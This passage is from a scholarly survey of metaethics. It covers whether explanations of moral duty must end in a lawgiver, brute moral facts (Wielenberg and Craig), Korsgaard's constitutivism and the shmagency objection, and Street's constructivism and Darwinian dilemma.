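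Wainwright also called God's existence self-explanatory, meaning that anyone who fully grasped God's nature would see why God exists. Wielenberg doubts that this makes sense. He adds that even if it does, no *other* fact explains why God's nature has this feature, so by his definition the fact is still brute. This second point depends on his definition, and a theist could say that a self-explanatory fact is less mysterious than one with no explanation. But Wielenberg could then claim that the badness of pain is self-explanatory too, because anyone who knows what pain is like can see why it is bad. That seems easier to believe than Wainwright's claim about God, since we do know what pain is like.

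Wainwright also argues, without relying on any general principle, that a theory gains support if it explains what another treats as a brute fact. Adams can explain why Marcus Aurelius's character was good by saying that it was merciful and so resembled God. Wielenberg rightly points out that this leaves unexplained why the Good is merciful. But many good things resemble God in many ways, so Adams might still explain more with fewer brute facts.

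### Comparing the two lists

Wielenberg probably makes the voluntarist's list too long. A voluntarist who says that being obligatory just is being commanded by God can explain why people ought to do what God commands, in the way that Schroeder described. That leaves only the identity itself and God's existence and character unexplained. Wielenberg's own list has no fixed length, and if Ross was right about our duties, it would need at least seven principles. But an atheist who believed that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and that people ought to produce the best balance of the two, would have a list as short as any theist's. So a preference for short lists favours simple moral theories, whether or not they mention God.

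The two lists also contain different kinds of claims. "God exists" is about the existence of a being, while "Pain is bad" is about a connection between two properties and could be true even if nobody were in pain. Many philosophers distrust necessary connections between distinct things, so they may find Wielenberg's facts more objectionable. But many of them also distrust the idea of a being that must exist, and theists themselves accept a necessary connection, because they hold that whatever God wills to happen must happen.

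Craig thinks the moral argument is part of a cumulative case for God that also includes the fine-tuning of the universe. Someone who finds the rest of that case convincing already believes in God and adds little to her beliefs by using him to explain morality. But someone unconvinced has to add a perfect, all-powerful person to her picture of the world to explain why pain is bad, when she was probably already surer that pain is bad than of any explanation of it. Which stopping point requires a person to assume less therefore depends on what she already has reason to believe, and the regress argument cannot settle that.

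### How cruelty makes an act wrong

Even if it is a brute fact that cruelty is wrong, Wielenberg still has to answer Mackie's question of what "because" means in the claim that an act is wrong because it is cruel. In 2009, he answered that "because" stands for necessity, meaning that causing pain just for fun is wrong in every possible world. This answer is too weak, since seven is also prime in every possible world where someone is cruel, but not because of the cruelty.

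In *Robust Ethics* (2014), Wielenberg said instead that natural features *make* moral features obtain, and he suggested that this making is a kind of causation. The abstract of *Erik J. Wielenberg's First Rebuttal* gives the example of coming across a child who has caught fire. The features of the situation cause you to have a duty to put out the flames. His model is the theistic doctrine that God keeps the world in existence from moment to moment. The natural features guarantee the duty in the same way that God's willing something guarantees that it happens.

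Terence Cuneo's review of *Robust Ethics* notes the worry that this explains something obscure by something more obscure, and reports Wielenberg's defence of leaving the making relation unexplained. Suppose a critic says we have reason to reject a theory if it contains an unexplained making relation between distinct properties. The critic apparently claims that one property of the theory, containing such a relation, *makes* it have another, being a theory we have reason to reject. So the objection itself seems to rely on an unexplained making relation. The argument is clever, but a critic could avoid it by saying only that theories of this kind are less likely to be true.

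### The debate of February 2018

Craig and Wielenberg debated at North Carolina State University about which of them had the better account of objective morality. They had written their speeches in advance and exchanged them over about fourteen months, as Craig explains in Reasonable Faith's *Moral Debate With Erik Wielenberg, Part One* (2018). Craig believes that there would be no objective moral values without God, but in the debate he defended the weaker claim that theism provides a sounder foundation for them than atheism does.

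In his opening speech, printed in Reasonable Faith's *Highlights From Debate with Erik Wielenberg. Part One* (2018), Craig first attacks Wielenberg's belief in abstract objects, which have no location and cause nothing. He says nobody should believe in such things without a compelling argument, and contrasts them with God, a concrete being who can act. He then asks how a physical situation could reach out to an abstract object such as goodness and "know" to pick it rather than, say, the square root of two, an idea he calls "a sort of Voodoo metaphysics".

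The objection is stronger against Wielenberg's description of states of affairs as abstract entities than against his account of causation. A flame that turns iron red causes the iron to be red without acting on the abstract property of redness. Likewise, Wielenberg claims that the fire causes someone to have a duty. As for why it causes a duty and not something else, he said in the discussion afterwards that every causal explanation eventually reaches a point where things simply work that way. Craig answered that we at least know that minds affect bodies, even if we don't know how, but do not know that natural facts cause moral ones. His point about causation is fair, but anyone who agrees that the duty to help depends on the child's being on fire already accepts some connection between the two.

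Craig's other main target was Wielenberg's view that people have a moral obligation to do something when they have decisive moral reasons to do it. Craig objected that this turns heroism into a duty, since giving up one's life for a stranger may be the best thing one could do. But that follows only if the reasons for doing the best thing are always decisive, and they may not be when a person also has reasons to go on living. Craig also said that moral reasons bind only people who want to act morally, while God's commands bind unconditionally. Realists like Wielenberg, however, think that moral reasons apply to people whatever they want. A critic can also raise the same objection to Craig's view by asking why God's commands bind someone who does not care about God.

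An audience member asked Craig why we should obey God. According to Reasonable Faith's *Highlights From Debate with Erik Wielenberg. Part Two* (2018), he gave two possible answers. The first was that God's commands constitute our obligations, and that this has no further explanation. The second was that God has commanded us to obey all his commands, including that one. Craig said that there is nothing wrong with a command that applies to itself. Even if he is right, such a command cannot create the duty to obey, as Cudworth had argued. Craig's first answer avoids that problem, and Wielenberg took it as an example of the unexplained moral axioms that he thinks everyone needs.

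Wielenberg also attacked Craig's theory. He said it arbitrarily makes God's commands the only source of obligation and leaves non-believers and psychopaths without duties. He also asked why God would give commands to people God knows will disobey, since this only adds wrongdoing to the evil they would do anyway. Craig replied that parents and governments can create obligations too, with God as the ultimate source, and that God's commands help people see they need forgiveness. Wielenberg answered that God could just tell them that what they do is evil.

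In Reasonable Faith's *Moral Debate With Erik Wielenberg, Part Two* (2018), Craig complains that Wielenberg mostly gave "so is your old man" responses, which throw an objection back instead of answering it. Such responses were often enough to counter the claim Craig chose to defend, because a fault shared by both theories does not make one less sound than the other. But they do not reassure a sceptic who thinks unexplained moral facts are unacceptable in any theory. Wielenberg had already accused Craig, in *An Inconsistency in Craig's Defence of the Moral Argument*, of relying on unexplained necessary connections. Adam Johnson, who organised the debate, has since offered a preliminary explanation of these connections on Craig's behalf. If it succeeds without adding new axioms, theism would gain an advantage on this point.

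The published version, Craig and Wielenberg's *A Debate on God and Morality* (2020), includes essays by five other philosophers. Morriston renews his objection that kindness would be good even without God. Michael Huemer argues that, on Craig's theory, hatefulness would be good if God's nature were hateful. He also thinks the theory makes morality subjective by making it depend on God's commands. Moreland replies for the theists that irreducible moral properties fit more naturally into a world that God made. Mark Linville argues that evolution would give atheists no reason to trust their moral beliefs.

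### Why follow the moral facts?

Kawall, who does not defend divine commands, thinks realists face their own Euthyphro dilemma. Critics of voluntarism say that God's commands are arbitrary if God has no reason for them. But on the realist's view, nothing explains why the basic moral facts are as they are. Kawall argues that if realists can stop at unexplained moral facts, voluntarists should be able to stop at God's unexplained preferences.

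People choose for reasons, so we can criticise someone who chooses without any. If realism is true, nobody chose that pain should be bad, so nobody chose it arbitrarily. Kawall mentions this difference between choices and unchosen facts but thinks it unimportant. He accepts that explanations have to end somewhere, and is more concerned with whether *our* choice to follow the moral facts would be arbitrary.

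Suppose morality requires generous people to give a certain amount with a certain frequency. A slightly different code, morality\*, gives more weight to how often people give and less to how much. There are facts about what each code requires, and a person could live by either. If someone says that it is morally better to follow morality, Kawall replies that it is morally\* better to follow morality\*. If she appeals to some other standard, such as rationality, he asks why she should follow that standard rather than a slightly different one. Her justification is either circular or never ends.

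A realist may answer that nobody needs a reason to go along with the laws of physics. Kawall points out that we have no choice about those laws. If we could choose to live under cartoon physics, and walk off cliffs safely as long as we did not look down, we would want a reason to prefer real physics. He also doesn't think it helps if moral facts are unlike all others. Even if right acts had little haloes, we could still ask why we should care about them.

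Shafer-Landau had claimed that some facts give people reasons by themselves. The fact that two and two make four, for example, is a reason to believe it. Kawall answers that this reason comes from the nature of belief, which aims at truth. Not all actions aim at being morally right in the way that beliefs aim at truth. A musician who tunes his guitar, for example, aims to make it sound better.

Kawall's argument is hard to answer in its own terms, but it applies to much more than morality. He admits that we can question the rules we use to form beliefs in the same way, and even the common-sense standpoint from which he asks his questions. A reader could then ask why she should accept the conclusion of a good argument rather than of a good\* one. If that question does not undermine Kawall's reasoning, it is unclear why its moral counterpart should undermine morality. A lawgiver would not help,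 because we can also ask why we should follow his commands rather than someone else's.

Cuneo has a narrower worry about authority. We could say that the Mafia's code gives its members "Mafioso reasons" to keep silent. If moral reasons are just the reasons that the moral code generates, it is unclear why they should outweigh the Mafia's. Cuneo thinks that explaining why moral reasons outweigh others would count in a theory's favour, though he is not sure that every theory must do so. Theists can say that God is more valuable than anything else, that greater values give weightier reasons, and that acting wrongly puts a person at odds with God.

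That explanation itself relies on an unexplained principle about how values give rise to reasons. Wielenberg could instead treat it as basic that a burning child's suffering is a stronger reason than any gangster's code. Korsgaard, who does not appeal to God either, objects that realists who answer this way merely insist that morality has authority over us.

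## Since 1992: Korsgaard's claim that rational agency ends the regress

Korsgaard made this complaint in lectures at Cambridge in November 1992, arguing that voluntarists do no better than realists. She thinks the regress ends in the ability, which everyone who acts already has, to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Philosophers call this kind of view constitutivism because it derives norms from what constitutes action, meaning what makes something an action. Enoch, in *Constitutivism*, calls the idea natural and attractive, although he has long argued against it. Its appeal is that it could explain the authority of reasons, and perhaps of morality, without relying on facts that are hard to place in the world or hard to know about.

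### The normative question

Korsgaard starts from situations where doing the right thing is hard. Most people will at some point have to take on a responsibility that seems too much for them or give up something that makes them happy, and a few will have to give up their lives. They will then want to know why they should do it, which Korsgaard calls the normative question.

A good explanation of how morality arose may fail to justify it. The eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville suggested, with irony, that politicians invented virtue to keep their human cattle in line. Even if that were true, few people who believed it would sacrifice much for virtue. So Korsgaard wants a justification that a person could still accept after learning why she has moral beliefs.

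### The thief who gets away

A voluntarist has to say where the lawgiver's authority comes from. Suppose it comes from power, as Hobbes said of both God and kings. Then a thief ought to leave other people's property alone only because the sovereign can punish him. If he gets away with the theft, the sovereign was not able to punish him, so he had no obligation, and Korsgaard concludes that on this view a crime that someone gets away with is no crime. The same problem arises if duties rest on the strength of people's feelings, because someone who feels no sympathy would have no duty to help anyone.

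No one can escape an omnipotent God, so the example of the thief works only against human rulers. But Korsgaard draws a more general lesson from it, which she credits to the eighteenth-century English clergyman Joseph Butler. The lesson is that authority is not a kind of power, since someone can have a right to obedience and not get it.

If the lawgiver's authority comes instead from gratitude or a contract, as Pufendorf thought, Korsgaard raises the prior-obligation objection that people must already have a duty to be grateful or to keep their contracts. Adams's identity claim about wrongness avoids both problems, but the normative question is still a difficulty for him. A woman who has to risk her life to do her duty may accept his account of wrongness and still ask why she should take the risk. That is presumably why Adams also appealed to the value of a relationship with God.

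### Ending the series by fiat

Realists such as Clarke, Price and Prichard saw that explanations of duty seem to go on forever, and replied that some acts are simply obligatory. Korsgaard says that they end the regress "by fiat", because they see that they need an answer that allows no further question and immediately conclude that they have one.

Korsgaard compares this with the cosmological argument for God's existence. According to that argument, anything that might not have existed needs something else to explain why it exists. If that other thing might not have existed either, it needs an explanation too, so something must exist necessarily, and this is God. David Hume raised two difficulties. The argument doesn't rule out that the necessary being is matter or the sun, and nobody needs to look for such a being unless they already assume that there must be an explanation of why contingent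 things had to exist.

Korsgaard thinks realists make both mistakes. They assume that there are some things people simply must do, and then identify these with the traditional moral duties. Someone who raises the normative question doubts both points. The comparison with the cosmological argument is at least as damaging to the regress argument for a lawgiver, which closely resembles it but concerns authority instead of existence. Leff attributed final authority to God, much as proponents of the cosmological argument attribute necessary existence to him.

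Korsgaard believes that moral questions have right and wrong answers, a view she calls procedural realism, and thinks that only a kind of nihilist would deny it. She rejects substantive realism, which adds that the answers are right because they match moral facts that exist independently of our ways of working them out. She hopes instead to explain moral reasons by what it is to have a will, much as Kant explained our reasons to take the means to our ends. Someone who has decided to catch a train, for example, has a reason to leave for the station, and few people think that this requires a special kind of fact. Kant's explanation was that deciding on an end, unlike merely wishing for it, includes setting oneself to take the means.

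### Whether realists have already answered

Suppose morality requires someone to die rather than do a certain act, and she asks whether she really must. Korsgaard says that the realist can only answer "Yes" or go through the reasons again. That may help if she is unsure whether morality requires the sacrifice in this case, but not if she doubts that moral requirements have any claim on her. Telling her that duties are real does not help either, because realists base that belief on their confidence that they have duties, and she has lost that confidence.

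Thomas Nagel, one of the realists Korsgaard criticises, had argued that the only way to defend the reality of reasons is to refute the arguments against it. In his view, pain seems to give a person a reason to change her situation, and if the sceptic's arguments fail, there is no special reason to doubt that it does. Korsgaard finds nothing wrong with this argument, but says it only expresses Nagel's confidence. Parfit replied that someone who knows she has decisive reasons to do something already knows why she should do it. If she is still not moved, she lacks motivation, and we should not expect any further truth about reasons to supply it.

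Korsgaard is probably right that realism will not reassure anyone who has lost faith in morality, but a theory of what makes moral claims true does not have to be reassuring. An engineer's explanation of why a bridge stands up can be correct without calming someone who is afraid to cross it. Korsgaard's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to realism as an answer to the regress of justification than as an answer to the regress of explanation.

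She also objects to how realism explains why people have moral concepts. Realists think people have them because they have noticed moral facts, "as it were wafting by". Korsgaard thinks people have them because they can question their own impulses and must decide what to do. In her view, "right" and "good" name whatever solves that problem. A realist could agree about why people need the concepts and add that some solutions are correct whether or not anyone has found them.

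### From a friendship to humanity

Korsgaard's own argument starts with reflection. Suppose the woman who promised to drive her friend to the airport wakes up and wants to stay in bed.

1. She can notice this wish and ask whether to act on it. Once she has asked, the wish alone does not settle the matter, and she needs a reason.
2. To treat the wish as a reason, she has to endorse acting on it, which takes a principle. She can also step back from any principle that comes from outside and ask why she should accept it. So it must be a principle that she regards as her own.
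3. Which principles she regards as her own depends on her *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She thinks of herself as a loyal friend, and a loyal friend would get up.
4. This identity is contingent. She might never have met the man, and she could end the friendship. So she can ask why she should live as his friend, and she can ask the same about her nationality, her profession or her religion.
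5. She cannot give up every such identity, because she would then have no reasons and could not act at all. She needs them because she is human, which here means a reflective animal that acts for reasons.
6. So her reason to live up to any particular identity comes partly from her humanity. If she treats any of them as a source of reasons, she must treat her humanity as one too, and value it.
7. She does act, so she must value her humanity.

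The regress is supposed to end with humanity because being human is not one more role that a person has taken on. Korsgaard finds a real example of the step from particular ties to humanity in the argument that people need to belong to particular communities. Philosophers who make this argument say that everyone's life would be meaningless without such ties. They are arguing on behalf of all human beings, and their argument does not rest on the customs of any one community.

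The argument also gives Korsgaard an answer to Barbeyrac, who had said that nobody can bind himself. She describes a reflecting person as a thinking self that makes the laws and an acting self that ought to obey them. The acting self does not always obey, but people who ignore their own conclusions feel guilt and regret, which suggests that they accept the thinking self's authority. She concludes that voluntarism is "true after all", with each person's own mind as the lawgiver.

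### Must we value humanity?

Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, calls Korsgaard's argument transcendental, meaning that it starts from something even a sceptic accepts and works back to what that presupposes. Barry Stroud argued in 1968 that such arguments show at most what we have to believe, which could still be false. Even if nobody can act without valuing humanity, humanity might have no value.

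Korsgaard answers that value can be found only from the point of view of someone making a choice. She compares it with colour. Nobody could open a man's skull and find the colours he sees, but anyone who thinks colours are unreal can go and look at a painting. Likewise, anyone who thinks values are unreal can go and make a choice. Stern thinks that one form of the argument can work on these terms. The result would be objective in the usual sense, because it would hold whichever values a person chose. But it would not give moral truths the independence from choosing beings that many believers and realists want.

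A realist is likely to object earlier, at step 2 or 3. The woman might say that she should get up because her friend needs a lift, without mentioning her idea of herself. According to Stern, the philosopher John Skorupski asked why some things could not be worth doing even if humanity had no value. Stern suggests that Korsgaard would find it just as mysterious for things to have value in themselves. So her argument depends on her case against realism and cannot also support that case.

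Nagel thought Korsgaard also looks for moral reasons in the wrong place. If a man dies rather than betray other people to a murderer, his reason surely concerns what would happen to them, not his picture of himself. Korsgaard says that some obligations are unconditional because someone who loses a fundamental part of her identity is as good as dead or worse. In *Kant's Fact of Reason as Source of Normativity*, Lueck objects with the example of a professor who could not go on thinking of himself as conscientious if he assigned grades by lot. If the threat to his identity obliges him to grade fairly, his duty is conditional on his wanting to avoid that loss, just as a reason not to buy one pair of shoes may depend on wanting to save for a better pair. Korsgaard's argument from humanity avoids part of this problem because it concerns what people commit themselves to by acting, not what they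 fear.

### A piece of chocolate

In earlier work on Kant, Korsgaard had used another regress, which starts from the goodness of the things people choose. Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, illustrates it with someone who decides to eat a piece of chocolate. In choosing it, he takes eating it to be objectively good, which means either good unconditionally or good because certain conditions hold. Eating chocolate is plainly not good unconditionally, so he looks for the conditions:

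1. Eating the chocolate is good only if he wants it.
2. Wanting it is not enough. A man with gout may want red meat, but it will not be good for him. So satisfying the desire must also contribute to his happiness.
3. His happiness is good only if he deserves it, which requires a good will.
4. A good will is good without any further condition, so the series ends there.

Korsgaard infers that the capacity for rational choice is the unconditioned condition of all other value. She adds that a person shares this capacity with every other rational being, so he must respect it wherever he finds it. This argument is about what makes objects good, whereas the argument from practical identity is about what a person must value to act at all.

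Kahn's *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* questions whether choice can have this role. Suppose he orders a pizza, and it is good because he is hungry and nobody stole the ingredients. The same facts make his choice rational. We could then equally well say that the choice is rational because the pizza is good, or that the pizza is good because the choice is rational. This is Socrates' question to Euthyphro, with human choice in place of the gods' love.

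He considers another objection more serious. Even if rational choice makes things good, only *correct* choices do so, since people also choose badly. So the capacity for rational choice is good only if people use it correctly, and the argument includes no account of correct use. A believer could accept steps 1 to 4 and add that a good will is one that follows God's dictates. Kahn notes that someone could equally say that a good will follows the dictates of Emma Woodhouse, the Jane Austen heroine who makes up her friend Harriet's mind for her. So even if this regress ends in a good will, it does not show that morality can do without a lawgiver.

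In 2007, the philosopher Rae Langton raised the simpler objection that something can confer value without having value itself. A registrar, for example, can marry a couple without being married. Korsgaard's argument seems to assume that only something with a certain status can confer that status, which is also one of the assumptions that generate the regress of authority. If that assumption is false, human choices could make chocolate good even if human beings had no special value.

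Korsgaard has since tried to extend the argument to other animals. Much of what people treat as good, such as the absence of pain, is good for them as animals, so she thinks they must value animals as well as rational beings. Kahn replies that a person might value her animal nature only because it belongs to a rational being. Korsgaard says nobody could sincerely believe this. If we were about to lose our reason and then be tortured, she argues, we would surely think the torture mattered. Kahn has put a similar case to his students, in which someone will wipe their memories before torturing them. Only a few say they should be afraid, so he thinks people could be sincerely indifferent in Korsgaard's case too.

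### How other people come in

Even if a woman must value her own humanity, it does not yet follow that she must value anyone else's. Consistency requires her to admit that her neighbour's humanity gives *him* reasons, just as hers gives her reasons. But an egoist can admit this and still value only her own humanity. Korsgaard accepts this objection to earlier arguments and tries to fill the gap with an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

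Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to share. Suppose a man uses "S" for a sensation that only he can identify, and his only test is whether he feels like calling it "S". Then he can never use the word wrongly, so it has no meaning. Korsgaard argues that reasons are like meanings in this respect. A reason determines what someone ought to do, so she must be able to get it wrong, and whatever binds her must be able to bind another person in the same way.

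Korsgaard supports this with everyday cases. If you call out a man's name in the street, he can walk on only by ignoring you, and he will probably feel he owes you an excuse. If he is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him, he realises that he would resent it and would think the other person ought to stop. He can fail to apply this to himself only if he hears your words as mere noise, and she thinks nobody can hear a language they know that way.

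According to Stern, critics have perhaps dismissed this part of the argument most brusquely. Skorupski and Nagel point out that an egoist's reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. Two people bidding for the same painting understand each other's reasons, but neither has a reason to help the other win. The tormentor case is stronger, because he would blame someone else for tormenting him. But an egoist who merely disliked being tormented, and did not think the other person had a duty to stop, would not be inconsistent.

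### Agents and shmagents

The best-known objection to constitutivism applies even if Korsgaard can derive the whole of morality from what it takes to act. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagines a sceptic who grants this and asks why he should be an agent. The sceptic may accept that every agent must aim to constitute himself as a unified person, as Korsgaard holds, or to make sense of what he does, as David Velleman holds. But he says he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without this aim.

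Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the objection with chess. To play chess at all, a player must try to checkmate her opponent, and this aim determines which moves are correct. But if the building is about to collapse, the correct move has no bearing on what she should do, because it matters only if she has a reason to play. Similarly, Enoch thinks the aim of agency gives a person reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent. That reason would have to come from something other than agency, so the regress would start again.

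Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is unlike a game in two ways. First, playing any game is already a way of being an agent. Second, a person can stop playing chess while she considers whether chess is worthwhile, but she cannot stop being an agent while she considers whether agency is, because considering reasons for action is something agents do. Even someone who thinks about ending her life is still asking for reasons and will need to act on her conclusion. If a shmagent did not care about reasons, it could recite Enoch's speech without posing a challenge, because it would not be asking for a reason.

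Enoch had foreseen an appeal to inescapability, and suggested that the sceptic could take part in agency under protest, without adopting its aims. Ferrero compares this sceptic to someone forced to play chess at gunpoint, who can make the moves without trying to win and so only pretends to play. But pretending is an intentional action, Ferrero argues, so nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one.

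The inescapability of agency does not explain why agency should have authority. Enoch later objected that where people have no alternative, questions about what they should do seem out of place. Silverstein gives the example of someone falling from a great height who cannot stop, and says it makes no sense to ask whether he should be falling. Silverstein also doubts that agency is inescapable, since people leave it whenever they fall asleep. They may have to act in order to leave it deliberately, but he argues that this does not make it inescapable, just as having to do something in his office in order to leave does not trap him there.

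Velleman answers, in an argument Silverstein develops, that the shmagent's question is ambiguous. On one reading, an agent is asking whether to remain an agent. People sensibly ask versions of this question when they consider taking a nap or a general anaesthetic, and a soldier may even have good reason to throw himself on a grenade. But agency's own norm can answer such questions, and it keeps its authority even when following it means ceasing to be an agent.

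The question may instead come from a being that is not an agent and wants a reason to become one. Silverstein thinks this makes no sense, because only beings who can act on reasons have reasons to do things. For example, people become agents again when they wake each morning, but they don't wake up for a reason. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, likewise argues that agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, agrees that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but thinks this reply overlooks shmagents who are considering whether to become agents. Silverstein would answer that a being that can consider this by reasoning about what to do is already an agent.

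Silverstein's reply works if being a reason *just is* being suitably related to the aim of agency. He says Enoch himself allows for such an explanation. But Adams and Boyd also end the regress with an identity, so constitutivists need some other argument that their identity is the right one.

Ferrero also admits that his reply disarms one kind of sceptic without proving him wrong, and that it does not guarantee that people have reason to be agents. If a woman discovered that she had no reason to be an agent, she would be rationally required to stop responding to reasons at once, but anything she did to comply would be another response to a reason.

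### What agency leaves open

Constitutivists also have to derive particular duties, and Ferrero notes that some critics think the nature of agency is too thin a basis for this. An aim vague enough that everyone who acts must have it may not rule anything out, while some people seem to act without any aim specific enough to forbid cruelty. Korsgaard herself says that acting on a law of one's own does not make a person moral, since that law could be to follow the desire of the moment or to serve one's own interests. Her arguments about humanity and other people have to exclude such laws.

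Bad actions raise another problem, for which Ferrero cites William FitzPatrick's 2005 critique of Korsgaard among other works. If someone is an agent only because she follows certain norms, then she seems not to be an agent when she breaks them, and nobody could criticise her for acting badly. Korsgaard's comparison with building a house suggests an answer. Anyone trying to build a house must be trying to build a shelter, but a builder can do it badly and end up with a leaky roof. A bad action could similarly be a failed attempt at something that all agents attempt.

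Kahn doubts that Korsgaard's argument from freedom supports this answer. Korsgaard argues that people must decide as if they were free, and that acting freely means acting on a principle one can will as a law. Kahn objects that everyone who makes a decision does so as if they were free, so no one can fail to. If everyone who makes a decision also acts on such a principle, the requirement to act on one forbids nothing.

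Korsgaard's defence of morality therefore depends on the argument about other people, though her account of authority does not. Without that argument, she may have shown that everyone who acts is bound by some law of their own, but what the law requires would still depend on how each person sees themselves. Street, also a constructivist, accepts something close to that conclusion.

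## Since 2006: values that depend on each person's standpoint

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, agrees with Korsgaard that a person's reasons come from the standpoint of someone who already values things. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she defines constructivism by this standpoint rather than by any procedure for reaching agreement. But she denies that the standpoint commits everyone to morality. What people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with, so two people who reason equally well may have different reasons. Street thinks the regress ends in those values and that they need no further support.

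### Questioning values one at a time

The woman who promised to drive her friend to the airport can ask whether loyalty matters as much as she thinks. To answer, she has to rely on other things she values, such as honesty or her friend's happiness. She can question those too, but only by relying on something else she values. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that whenever we reflect on our values, we hold some judgments fixed, at least for the moment, while we examine others.

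Suppose the woman now asks whether all her values, taken together, are correct. A realist thinks this question has an answer, because her values either match the moral facts or they don't. Street thinks the question has no content, because there is no standard left by which to answer it. It is like asking whether Milwaukee is further north without saying further north than what. According to the regress argument for a lawgiver, a whole scale of values needs a meta-value to justify it. If Street is right, no such justification is needed.

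Sartre also said that nothing justifies a scale of values, but he thought people choose their values. Street thinks people mostly find that they already have values, and that they can justify each one by the others.

Street's view can explain some of the doubts people have about their values as a whole. A convert who says that everything he used to care about was worthless is judging his old values by his new ones. But someone can also wonder whether every human being has missed something important, and that question seems to make sense. Street therefore needs a separate argument that there are no moral facts for us to miss.

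### How someone can be wrong about her own reasons

According to Street, something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is a reason would withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout by the philosopher Selim Berker, gives the example of someone who thinks he must get to Rome immediately. If flying is the only way to get there in time, he has a reason to get on a plane, even if he believes he could take a train. Street thinks this follows from what it is to judge that one must do something. Nobody fully aware that he had to be in Rome, and that only a plane would get him there, could sincerely think he had no reason to board one.

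People can be wrong about their reasons because they don't know the facts, and their values can also conflict. Beth thinks she must eat the chili in front of her and that she must live a long and healthy life, but she doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street's solution is that the judgment that is more deeply Beth's takes priority. How deeply a judgment is hers depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values. Similarly, a man who thinks that foreigners deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgment would not survive comparison with his other values. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, try to define more exactly what follows from a person's practical commitments.

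*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) argues that this allows for less error than it seems to. Beth can be wrong about the chili because she cares more about staying alive. But on this view, nobody can be wrong about all of their deepest values at once, and a man whose other values are just as hostile to foreigners is not mistaken about how to treat them.

Berker raises a different problem. Suppose a woman judges that her brother must get to Rome, and flying is the only way. It follows from her judgment that he has a reason to fly, but he may not have one, since she may be wrong about what he must do. So a claim about someone's reasons can follow from a person's judgments without being true. To show that such a claim is true, Street needs the further claim that each person's judgments settle that person's *own* reasons. Street says that her theory relies on no assumptions about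 what people ought to do, but Berker thinks this is one.

We can then ask what makes the further claim true. Street holds that no normative truth is independent of our attitudes, so it seems our attitudes must make this claim true too. The same question arises about that fact, and so on without end. Berker notes that this series goes "all the way out" rather than "all the way down". The woman's values already make it true that she ought to drive to the airport, and the later facts are about how her values make it true. The same attitudes could ground many facts in the series, and it is unclear whether all of these facts are normative. So the series may be harmless, but it is not obvious that Street's way of ending the regress of justification also ends the regress of explanation.

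### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's best-known argument against realism concerns how we came to have our values:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value.
2. According to realism, some truths about value are independent of everything we value.
3. So the realist has to say either that natural selection's influence had nothing to do with those truths or that it led us towards them.
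4. If it had nothing to do with them, our values could match them only by an extraordinary coincidence, and most of our values are probably mistaken.
5. If it led us towards them, our ancestors must have had more descendants partly because they could recognise truths about value. This is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a better one. Certain values simply made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them survive and reproduce.
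6. So realists have to accept either that most of our values are probably mistaken or a poor scientific explanation.
7. If truths about value depend on what we value, neither problem arises.

To support the first premise, Street points out that people in very different cultures think they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help others who have shared food with them or groomed them. Natural selection probably shaped our considered moral judgments indirectly, by acting on simpler inherited tendencies that then influenced them. If we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by others, we would probably think differently about killing stepchildren.

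Street compares the possibility in step 4 to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist may answer that reason works like a compass, since people have spent thousands of years correcting their values by thinking about them. Street replies that people could only test some of their values against others. If most of the values they started with were mistaken, then most of the values they used to correct them were mistaken too.

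In support of step 5, she says it is easy to see why noticing fires and predators helped our ancestors, because a fire can burn an animal and a predator can eat it, while a non-natural moral truth can do neither. The idea that our ancestors were detecting moral truths also doesn't explain why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of us now think is wrong. The rival hypothesis explains this easily, because members of one's own group were more likely to be relatives or to return a favour.

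Street argues that naturalists still face the problem in a different form, even though natural facts can affect survival. If goodness would be the same natural property whatever people valued, naturalists need to explain how natural selection led us to identify the right property. She doesn't count Railton's account of a person's good as realist. In Railton's example, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of what he would want if he knew more, and they might not be good for him if he had different desires.

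Her own explanation is that breaking our bones is bad because we evolved to dislike it and this dislike survives comparison with our other values. Her answer to Socrates' question to Euthyphro is therefore that things are ultimately valuable because we value them. But once people have many values, they can discover that something they had ignored is valuable too.

### Whether pain is an exception

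Wielenberg treats the badness of pain as a basic fact that needs no explanation. Street argues that even pain is not bad independently of our attitudes. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. If "pain" means only the sensation, a patient could come to enjoy it, and it is hard to see why he would then have a reason to stop it. If "pain" means a sensation that the person dislikes, its badness depends partly on the dislike, which is an evaluative attitude.

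Many realists can accept that pain involves dislike. They can say that a sensation is bad because the person who has it dislikes it, but that nobody's attitude makes it true that disliked sensations are bad. If a man in agony sincerely believes that pain doesn't matter, his agony still seems bad for him. Street's argument affects how realists should define pain more than whether they can call it bad.

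### How realists have replied

Enoch and Wielenberg both answered the dilemma in 2010 by looking for something that could explain why our moral beliefs match the moral facts, even though neither causes the other.

Enoch starts from the claim that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection led our ancestors to value things that helped them survive. If survival is good, these values were already close to the truth, although our ancestors never detected any moral facts. We can then correct the remaining errors by reasoning. Enoch concedes that it is still somewhat lucky that natural selection favoured something good.

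Wielenberg's explanation assumes that any creature with certain mental abilities has moral rights. A creature also needs those abilities to believe it has rights, so anyone who believes they have rights is correct. Natural selection produced the abilities, so it explains both the rights and the belief in them.

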